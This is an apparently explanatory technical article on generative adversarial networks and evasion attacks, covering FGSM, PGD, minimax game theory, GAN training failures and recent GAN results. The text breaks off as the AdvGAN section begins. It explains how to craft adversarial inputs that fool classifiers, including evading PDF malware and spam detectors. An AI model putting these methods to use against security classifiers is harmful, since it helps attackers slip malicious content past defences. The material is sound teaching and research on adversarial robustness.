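# Generative adversarial networks and evasion attacks: one minimax game used to generate data, to fool classifiers and to harden them

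## Background: classifiers, evasion attacks and zero-sum games

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train in competition. A generator produces artificial samples, usually images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. An evasion attack changes the input to an already trained classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might misspell a telltale word to get past a filter. Research on the two began separately, but the mathematics is largely the same: two parties adjust different things, one to raise a number and the other to lower it. Researchers have since used generators to attack classifiers and have trained classifiers against attackers. The outcome depends a good deal on which party is held fixed and which has to commit first.

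### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted label. The function also depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small.

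That search uses gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each quantity increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. A trainer computes the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, and moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. The loss also depends on the input, so an attacker can leave the weights alone, compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, and move the input along it to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, can compute both.

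A classifier with three inputs has weights (2, −1, 1) and no constant term. On the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), its score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a positive score is correct, the cross-entropy loss for a score $s$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, here 0.34. The gradient with respect to the weights is −0.29 times the input, roughly (−0.14, −0.06, −0.03), and the gradient with respect to the input is −0.29 times the weights, roughly (−0.58, 0.29, −0.29). A trainer uses the first gradient to adjust the weights, while an attacker uses the second to alter the input. Because the second gradient is a multiple of the weights, knowing them is very useful to an attacker.

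### Evasion attacks

In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its start to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Non-linear classifiers looked safer for some years afterwards. As late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples when the classifier was non-linear. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure did not show that non-linear ones would withstand a better attack.

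*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; freely available copy dated 2017) describes a better attack, which followed the gradient to lower a classifier's "malicious" score step by step. Whenever the altered sample strayed beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attack pulled it back. It easily evaded several types of PDF malware detector, including neural networks. An optional term drew the altered sample towards regions where legitimate samples are common, because a classifier's score is unreliable far from any training data. Some later attacks use a discriminator for this purpose.

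Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the same phenomenon from image recognition. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a network output a chosen label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $m$ the number of pixel values. The changes turned out to be hardly visible. Szegedy and colleagues named the results adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input made so that a classifier gets it wrong although a person would label it correctly. They also found transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. On MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of cases in a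 network with two layers of 100. Random noise, although larger on average than those perturbations, caused none.

Evasion attacks leave the training data untouched, unlike poisoning attacks, which tamper with it. Most evasion attacks also limit the change to any one pixel to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. This budget is meaningful only relative to the range of pixel values, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change that large is very visible in a photograph, though people can still read a black-and-white digit through it.

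Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a given outcome, whereas an attacker with a budget looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Biggio and Roli argue that the budget version is the right one for judging security, and they call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. Their reasoning seems sound, because moving the threshold a little easily stops an input that only just crosses the decision boundary, and a real attacker has no reason to keep the change minimal. The budget version also fits a game because it defines in advance which moves the attacker may make.

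In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label and so raises the loss on the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$ and so lowers $L(\theta, x', t)$, where $x'$ is the altered input. Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", because older security work used "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

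Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target classifier's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and must either query the target and learn from its answers, or attack a substitute model and hope the attack transfers to the target. Biggio and colleagues already described the substitute approach: collect similar data, label it with the target's own answers if they are available, train a substitute on it and attack that. Attack generators introduced another category, the semi-white-box attack, which needs the target's gradients only while the generator is training. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), still treats white-box and black-box evasion separately and covers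 transfer in its own section.

A "black-box" attacker may know more than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli note that someone attacking an image classifier knows the task, knows that the inputs are pixels, and can guess fairly well what the training data looked like.

### The fast gradient sign method and its repeated form

The cheapest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

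$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every coordinate of the input by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. It uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and ignores their sizes. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, this would be the best possible attack within the budget, because each coordinate's change would add to the loss independently of the others.

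For the three-input classifier above, the signs of the input gradient are (−, +, −). With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, the attacked input is (0.25, 0.45, −0.15) and its score is 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.15 = −0.1. The score changes sign, and the loss rises from 0.34 to 0.74. The score drops by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, which is the largest drop the budget allows. This example lets inputs go below zero. If they were pixels confined to the range from 0 to 1, the third would stop at 0, the score would be +0.05 and the attack would narrowly fail. Random changes are much weaker. Of the eight ways to move each coordinate up or down by 0.25, only the FGSM change flips the sign; the next best lower the score by 0.5.

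The budget can be much smaller when a classifier has many inputs instead of three, because it limits the change to each input separately, while the effects on the score add up. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. A linear classifier with that many inputs, the same average absolute weight of 4/3 and the same score of 0.9 would flip at a budget of about 0.0009.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that neural networks in general are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Their experiments were consistent with this explanation. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%, and the deeper network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later measurements count against the explanation, at least in its simplest form. *Computing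 Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still work when the loss is non-linear, because it only needs a direction in which the loss rises substantially.

If the loss does bend, however, a single large step may overshoot or head off in a direction that was only good at the start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and computed the gradient afresh at each. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the method goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD), even though the attacker is climbing:

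$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel budget, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid pixel range. The gradient is taken at the current point $x^t$, as Kurakin and colleagues write it; the formula printed by Mądry and colleagues has the original $x$ there, presumably by mistake. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and the chosen label $t$ replaces $y$. The attacker can also start from a random point within the budget and run the procedure several times.

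PGD gains nothing over FGSM on the three-input classifier, because the signs of the gradient never change and five steps of 0.05 end at the same point as one step of 0.25. Taking several steps does matter for deep networks. Kurakin and colleagues ran both methods on 50,000 photographs against Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. FGSM cut accuracy by half at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, but larger budgets did little more damage until they passed 32. The repeated method did more harm at budgets below 48 and left the pictures more recognisable. Neither method is guaranteed to find the strongest attack. PGD can stop at a point that is only better than its neighbours, so a failed attack does not show that the classifier is safe.

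### Zero-sum games

Attacking a fixed classifier is an ordinary maximisation problem. It becomes a game when the classifier's owner can respond, as in adversarial training, where the owner trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against it. The game is zero-sum if one side tries to raise the same quantity that the other tries to lower, so that whatever one gains, the other loses.

Suppose that a defender can deploy one of two classifiers and an attacker can use one of two attacks. The entries are invented and give the number of mistakes the classifier makes per ten attacked inputs, which the defender wants to minimize and the attacker wants to maximize.

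| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Classifier 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker sees the choice and picks the column with more mistakes. Classifier 1 then makes 4 mistakes and Classifier 2 makes 3, so the defender chooses Classifier 2. The minimax value, which is the smallest of the row maxima, is therefore 3. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the row with fewer mistakes. Attack A then causes 2 mistakes and Attack B causes 1, so the attacker chooses Attack A. The maximin value, which is the largest of the column minima, is therefore 2.

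Maximin can never exceed minimax, in this table or any other. For any row and column, the smallest number in the column is at most the entry where the two cross, and that entry is at most the largest number in the row. Every column minimum is therefore at most every row maximum, so the largest column minimum (maximin) is at most the smallest row maximum (minimax). This means a player does at least as well moving second as moving first.

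A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is pure if each player makes one fixed choice. The table has no pure equilibrium because one player always gains by switching. The attacker prefers B against Classifier 2, the defender prefers Classifier 1 against B, the attacker prefers A against Classifier 1, and the defender prefers Classifier 2 against A. If the 1 in the table were a 4, Classifier 2 and Attack B would form a pure equilibrium, and minimax and maximin would both be 3. A finite zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium exactly when minimax and maximin are equal.

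With the original numbers, the players can still reach an equilibrium if they randomise. If the defender uses Classifier 1 a quarter of the time and Classifier 2 otherwise, either attack causes 2.5 mistakes on average. If the attacker uses A and B equally often, either classifier also makes 2.5 mistakes on average. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so these strategies form a mixed equilibrium, which closes the gap between 2 and 3.

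John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always works when each player has finitely many options and may randomise over them. The average payoff is then linear in each player's probabilities. Later versions of the theorem require only that each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set (a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points), and that the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and a concave one like a dome.

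A simple payoff can break this condition. Let the defender choose a number $u$ and the attacker a number $v$, both between 0 and 1, with loss $(u - v)^2$. If the attacker commits first, the defender copies the number and the loss is 0. If the defender commits first, the best choice is ½, and the attacker answers with 0 or 1 for a loss of ¼. The loss is convex in the defender's number, as the condition requires, but it is convex rather than concave in the attacker's number, and the two values differ.

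Neural networks also fail the theorem's condition on the defender's side, because their loss is not convex in the weights. Mądry and colleagues state that it is not concave in the perturbation either. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation with a method that would have been exact for a convex loss but gave only an approximation for neural networks. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so minimax and maximin may still coincide for a particular network and budget, but someone has to show it for that case.

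## The original generative adversarial network, 2014

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used a contest similar to an evasion attack, but to make new inputs from random numbers rather than alter existing ones. They wanted a model that could train on a collection of images and then produce more images from the same distribution. Many deep generative models of the time relied on Markov chains, which reach a sample through a long series of small random changes, or on approximate inference of hidden variables. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only backpropagation for training, and their generator produced a sample in one forward pass.

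The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ from a simple distribution $p_z$ and turns it into a sample $G(z)$. The distribution of these samples, $p_g$, depends on the generator's weights. There is no formula for $p_g$; one can only draw samples from it. The discriminator $D$ is a two-class classifier, and $D(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks learn throughout training, so each faces a changing opponent.

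### The value function and the training algorithm

The two networks adjust their weights to move one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The average of $\log D(x)$ over real samples is high when the discriminator gives them probabilities near 1, and the generator does not affect this average. The average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ over generated samples is high when the discriminator gives them probabilities near 0. The generator lowers this second average by producing samples that the discriminator rates as real.

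Neither logarithm in $V$ can exceed zero, so a discriminator that is always right and fully confident scores 0, the maximum. One that outputs ½ for every sample scores $2\log\frac12 = -\log 4$, about −1.386. $V$ is −2 times the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier trained on real and generated samples in equal proportion, except that the generated class keeps changing as the generator trains.

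Goodfellow and colleagues' Algorithm 1 alternates between the players:

1. Draw a small batch of random inputs and an equally large batch of training examples. Move the discriminator's weights a little way up the gradient of $V$ on these batches. Do this $k$ times.
2. Draw a fresh batch of random inputs. Move the generator's weights a little way down the gradient of the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$.

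Ideally the discriminator would reach its optimum before every generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation and because a discriminator trained to completion on a finite dataset would overfit. They instead trained the discriminator for $k$ steps before each generator step, which keeps it near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. Their experiments used $k = 1$, which requires the least computation.

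By the chain rule, the generator's gradient for a single sample is

$$\nabla_{\theta_g} \log(1 - D(G(z))) = \left(\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta_g}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \log(1 - D(x)) \Big|_{x = G(z)}$$

The last factor is the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. A white-box evasion attack would use this gradient to change the sample itself, whereas the generator's step uses it to change the weights that produced the sample, which alters later samples. The generator never receives a training image directly and learns about the data only through this gradient. After training, the discriminator is not needed to produce samples.

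### What the proof establishes

Suppose the generator is fixed. Writing both averages as integrals over $x$ gives

$$V = \int p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,dx$$

If the discriminator can be any function at all, its value at each $x$ is a separate choice. At a given point it has to maximise $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, where $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b = p_g(x)$ and $y = D(x)$. Setting the derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$ to zero gives $y = a/(a+b)$, so the optimal discriminator is

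$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Therefore, $D^*/(1 - D^*)$ equals the ratio of the two densities. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) treats estimating this ratio as the central mechanism of GANs. He also suggests that the discriminator could be seen as a teacher, since it passes everything it has learned to the generator.

Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. Let $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$ be the even mixture of the two distributions. Each denominator $p_{\text{data}} + p_g$ equals $2m$, and taking the two factors of 2 out of the logarithms gives

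$$C(G) = \max_D V = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are equal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the two KL terms, so the same is true of it. The minimum of $C(G)$ is therefore $-\log 4$, and the generator reaches it only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$.

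A world with just two possible images makes the formula concrete. Let the data produce them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the generator with probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The optimal discriminator answers 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 for the common image and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 for the rare one. The value is then

$$0.8\ln 0.615 + 0.2\ln 0.286 + 0.5\ln 0.385 + 0.5\ln 0.714 = -1.285$$

against a minimum of −1.386. Half of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.051 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms).

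When the generator's distribution matches the data distribution, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, because no other discriminator does better and every generator gives $V = -\log 4$ against a discriminator that always outputs ½. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, so the minimax and maximin values are equal. The idealised game also has the convex-concave form required by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because $V$ is linear in $p_g$ for a fixed discriminator and concave in $D$ for a fixed generator.

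Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that a version of their algorithm converges. They assume that both players have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that each update changes $p_g$ itself to lower $C$. $C$ is convex in $p_g$ because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in $p_g$, so small enough downhill steps lead to its single minimum.

Real training meets none of these assumptions exactly. The generator can produce only the distributions its architecture allows, and $V$ is not convex in the weights that training updates. The discriminator takes one step instead of being fully optimised. $p_{\text{data}}$ is known only through a finite training set, and a generator that matched that set perfectly would merely reproduce it. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their networks lack theoretical guarantees but point out that such networks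 perform well in practice. Two years later, Goodfellow knew of no theoretical argument for or against convergence when training updates the weights.

### A generator loss that goes flat

Early in training, generated images look nothing like the data, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence. The generator has the most to learn at this stage, but the gradient it gets from $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is close to zero.

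Suppose the discriminator's last layer computes a score $a$ and turns it into a probability $D = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. The derivative of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$. If the discriminator gives a generated sample a probability of 0.01, the generator's gradient is scaled by 0.01, and the loss has saturated. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator should maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Its derivative is $1 - D$, here 0.99, which makes the gradient 99 times larger. Both losses give the same update direction for any single sample and differ only in how they weight the samples. The substitute shifts most of the weight from samples that already pass as real to those that fail.

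The substitute keeps the same equilibrium, but, as Goodfellow points out, the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose that the discriminator's output for a generated sample rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The generator's payoff $\log D$ rises by 0.69, while the discriminator's payoff falls by only about 0.01. No single value function describes both players, and the derivation that ends in the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not apply to the generator's new objective. The GAN that people usually train is therefore a slightly different game from the one in the theorem. The substitute is now so standard that *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives it as the generator's step when summarizing the 2014 algorithm, although Algorithm 1 itself uses the original loss.

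The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a related weakness. Suppose that all real data are at 0 on a line and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. For any $\theta$ other than 0, the two distributions do not overlap, a perfect discriminator can tell them apart, and the divergence is $\log 2$. Because it is the same for $\theta = 10$ as for $\theta = 0.1$, it does not show the generator which way to move. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) names this problem as part of the motivation for the Wasserstein GAN of 2017. That version measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, which in this example is $|\theta|$. Its discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and the scores of two inputs may not differ by more than the distance between the inputs.

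### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks on MNIST, the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Since $p_g$ has no formula, they could not compute how probable the generator makes a test image, so they estimated it with a Parzen window. They centred a narrow Gaussian on each generated sample, averaged the Gaussians into a density and reported the mean log density of the test images, where higher is better.

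| Model | MNIST | Toronto faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN leads on MNIST, 225 to 214. On faces an autoencoder scores higher, by about as much as the uncertainty in the comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate has rather high variance and works badly in high-dimensional spaces, but they used it because they knew of nothing better. An MNIST digit has 784 dimensions, so the GAN's lead is weak evidence that it modelled the digits better.

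"Generative Adversarial Nets" claimed only that its pictures were at least competitive with those of the better existing methods. The samples are random draws, and some appear beside the nearest training image to show that the network had not memorised the training data. The experiments showed that the method could work, but they did not test the theorem, since nobody could measure whether $p_g$ had come close to $p_{\text{data}}$.

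### Why gradient steps can circle

Gradient training can fail even when a game has an equilibrium. Goodfellow's example is the value function $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to lower it and the other chooses $y$ to raise it, with an equilibrium at $x = y = 0$. The function is linear in each variable, so it satisfies the convexity and concavity conditions that neural networks do not meet.

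If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new values are

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, whatever the starting point. With $\eta = 0.1$, players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). After 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium forever.

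Algorithm 1 updates the players in turn, so each update uses the other's latest value. On $xy$ this keeps the path from spiralling outwards, but the players still loop round the equilibrium without approaching it. The convergence proof makes a much stronger assumption, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step. Suppose that $y$ must lie between −1 and 1 and reaches its optimum before every step of $x$. Then $y$ equals the sign of $x$, the value becomes $|x|$, and small enough steps bring $x$ arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the full optimisation with a single step removes this guarantee.

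The toy game's value function, $xy$, matches that of a simple Wasserstein GAN up to a sign. In this GAN, all real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single number $x$, and the discriminator's score is a straight line through the origin with slope $y$.

### Mode collapse

A generator may turn many different random inputs into nearly the same output, so that its samples look real but lack variety. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014 and warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. It is now usually called mode collapse, where a mode is a region in which the data are concentrated. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare, but generators commonly collapse partially, for example by repeating the same colours and textures or showing one dog from several angles.

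The two-image example shows how this happens. Against a discriminator fixed at (0.615, 0.286), each copy of the common image contributes $\ln 0.385 = -0.956$ to the value and each copy of the rare one only −0.336. The generator's best reply is to produce the common image every time, which lowers the value from −1.285 to −1.594. Once the discriminator has adjusted, to 0.444 for the common image and 1 for the rare one, the value rises to −1.237, which is worse for the generator than before it collapsed. The discriminator now rates the rare image as certainly real, so the generator's next best reply is to produce only that image, and after that it switches back. In an experiment by Metz and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, a GAN trained to imitate several clusters of points behaved similarly. It produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject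 it.

Goodfellow traces mode collapse to the order of play. In the minimax order, the generator has to allow for the discriminator's response, so its best choice is to match the data. In the maximin order, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to put all its probability on the single point the discriminator rates most real. Gradient steps do not clearly favour either order. The two orders have the same value in the idealised game, so a gap like the one in the classifier table above cannot explain the collapse. The cause is the generator's choice of response. When the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, a collapsed generator scores exactly as well as one that matches the data.

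Researchers once blamed mode collapse on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they thought tolerated missing modes. Goodfellow gives two reasons to doubt this. GANs also drop modes when trained to minimise a divergence that heavily penalises missing ones, and generators often settle on fewer modes than they have the capacity to produce. Both observations suggest that the training procedure is the cause. The unrolled GAN addresses this by computing the generator's gradient through several future steps of the discriminator, so that the generator accounts for the discriminator's response. Ten steps or fewer already reduced the problem noticeably. Another remedy gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch, so that it can detect samples that are too similar.

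### GANs without an equilibrium

Cycling and collapse are failures to reach an equilibrium. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (titled *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* in the conference version), Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) asked whether an equilibrium always exists. If some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly, that setting and a discriminator that gives the same output everywhere form an equilibrium. Practical generators often cannot reproduce the data exactly, partly because designers restrict them to stabilise training.

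Farnia and Ozdaglar give a simple counterexample. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ in every direction. The generator is linear, $G(z) = Wz + u$, with standard normal input $z$. A constraint keeps $W$ from stretching any direction by a factor of more than 1, so the generator's output always varies less than the data. They prove that the original GAN game with an unrestricted discriminator then has no Nash equilibrium. They prove similar results for several other kinds of GAN, including the Wasserstein GAN in one dimension.

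A one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 2$ shows why. The generator matches the data most closely when its output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimal discriminator then outputs 1/3 at $x = 0$, where generated samples are too common, and 0.94 at $x = 3$, where they are too rare. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting its whole output to one side, and the further it shifts, the more it gains. The original position is therefore optimal in the minimax sense only because the discriminator would adjust to any shift.

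A GAN can have an equilibrium even when its generator cannot match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the corresponding Wasserstein games have one if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

They also tested image generators, training three standard kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. In all six runs it fell rapidly, and the pictures lost their quality completely. Training had therefore stopped at points that were not equilibria, even though the pictures there had been good. The test does not rule out equilibria elsewhere in these games. It does show that a generator learns to exploit a discriminator's errors once the discriminator stops updating,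 much as an attack generator such as AdvGAN does with a fixed classifier.

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium as a replacement. Under this definition, the generator's alternatives are evaluated after the discriminator can adjust, with a penalty that grows with the square of the adjustment. They prove that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN always belongs to such an equilibrium. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) lists other candidates, including mixed equilibria and the "local minimax" point, which also accounts for the order of moves. The choice among these concepts matters less for a generative model than it might seem, because the user needs good samples and discards the discriminator.

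### GANs and diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most of the work GANs were invented to do. A diffusion model is trained without an opponent and generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, running its network tens or hundreds of times. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, describe diffusion and the closely related flow matching as the dominant frameworks for images and other continuous data. GANs are still faster because they need only one pass.

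Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that GANs fell behind partly because of an avoidable reputation. In their view, an unstable loss made researchers cling to old architectures and a collection of poorly understood tricks. They therefore replaced the loss. The classic discriminator only has to separate real from generated samples, and if one boundary does that, the generator can push all its samples just across the boundary and stop. Huang and colleagues adopted a "relativistic" loss, which compares each generated sample with a real one. If $D$ is an unbounded score that is higher for real samples, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability, the value is

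$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator raises this value and the generator lowers it. Each comparison involves a particular real sample, so one boundary for the whole dataset is no longer enough.

To stop the cycling, Huang and colleagues added two penalties on the squared length of the discriminator's input gradient, one on real samples and one on generated samples. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat so that it doesn't push the generator away again. They prove that either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. In the toy game, subtracting $\frac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from the second player's payoff $xy$, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, turns the outward spiral into an inward one that shrinks by roughly 5% per step.

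Huang and colleagues tested the loss on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits and so fall into 1,000 equally common modes. With both penalties, training with the classic loss produced 693 modes, while training with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. With the penalty on real samples alone, training diverged early for both losses, even though the theorem covers that case for the relativistic loss. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the theorem's assumption that training starts near the equilibrium, which is hardly ever true early on. The proof gives good reason to try the penalties, but it does not explain why training from scratch succeeds.

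With a modern architecture, the resulting network, R3GAN, did well against diffusion models of moderate size. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the statistics of its internal features; lower is better. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the leading older design, and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needs 200 network passes. On ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 2.09, against 2.23 for a diffusion model with 79 passes. It covered the ImageNet data slightly less well than many diffusion models did, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text, the tasks for which diffusion models became known.

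Others have since trained GANs on ImageNet at 256 × 256. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that simply enlarging a GAN often makes training diverge, and that the learning rate has to fall as the network gets wider. The same group improved its result in May 2026 with *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*. The strongest diffusion model in their comparison comes from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). Two methods from autumn 2026 also generate an image in one pass but use no discriminator. Park and colleagues first train a network to remove noise from images and then match the statistics of its output to those of the data. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) trains a generator by regression on fixed targets.

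| System, ImageNet at 256 × 256 | Kind | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-XL/2 (2025) | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| CAT-H/2 (2026) | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| Priming-L (2026) | one-step, no discriminator | 1 | 1.19 |
| TDAC (2026) | one-step, no discriminator | 1 | below 1.1 |
| Diffusion transformer with representation autoencoder (2025) | diffusion | 500 | 1.13 |

GANs have come close to the best diffusion models with a tiny fraction of the computation per image, but other models now also generate images in one pass, and GANs do not have the best FID among them. Small differences in FID are weak evidence of image quality. Huang and colleagues note that a discriminator built on an ImageNet classifier lowers the FID without improving human viewers' judgements of the images, and Park and colleagues mention a system that reached an FID of 0.72 because its training optimised FID directly.

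Adversarial training is also still used to compress slow diffusion models into fast ones. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) start a one-step generator from the weights of a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model and train it against a discriminator with the substitute loss from 2014. The compressed models scored a better FID than the many-step originals. Li and colleagues present ROAD as an exception, because most such systems use an adversarial loss only to assist a heavier training objective.

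## AdvGAN: a generator trained to fool a fixed classifier

A generator can learn from any network that scores its output and passes back a gradient. In the original GAN, that network is the discriminator, which changes throughout training. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a second network, a pretrained image classifier that stays fixed. The paper's attack, AdvGAN, trains a generator to alter images so that this classifier mislabels them, while a discriminator learns to tell altered images from untouched ones.

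### Three networks and one loss

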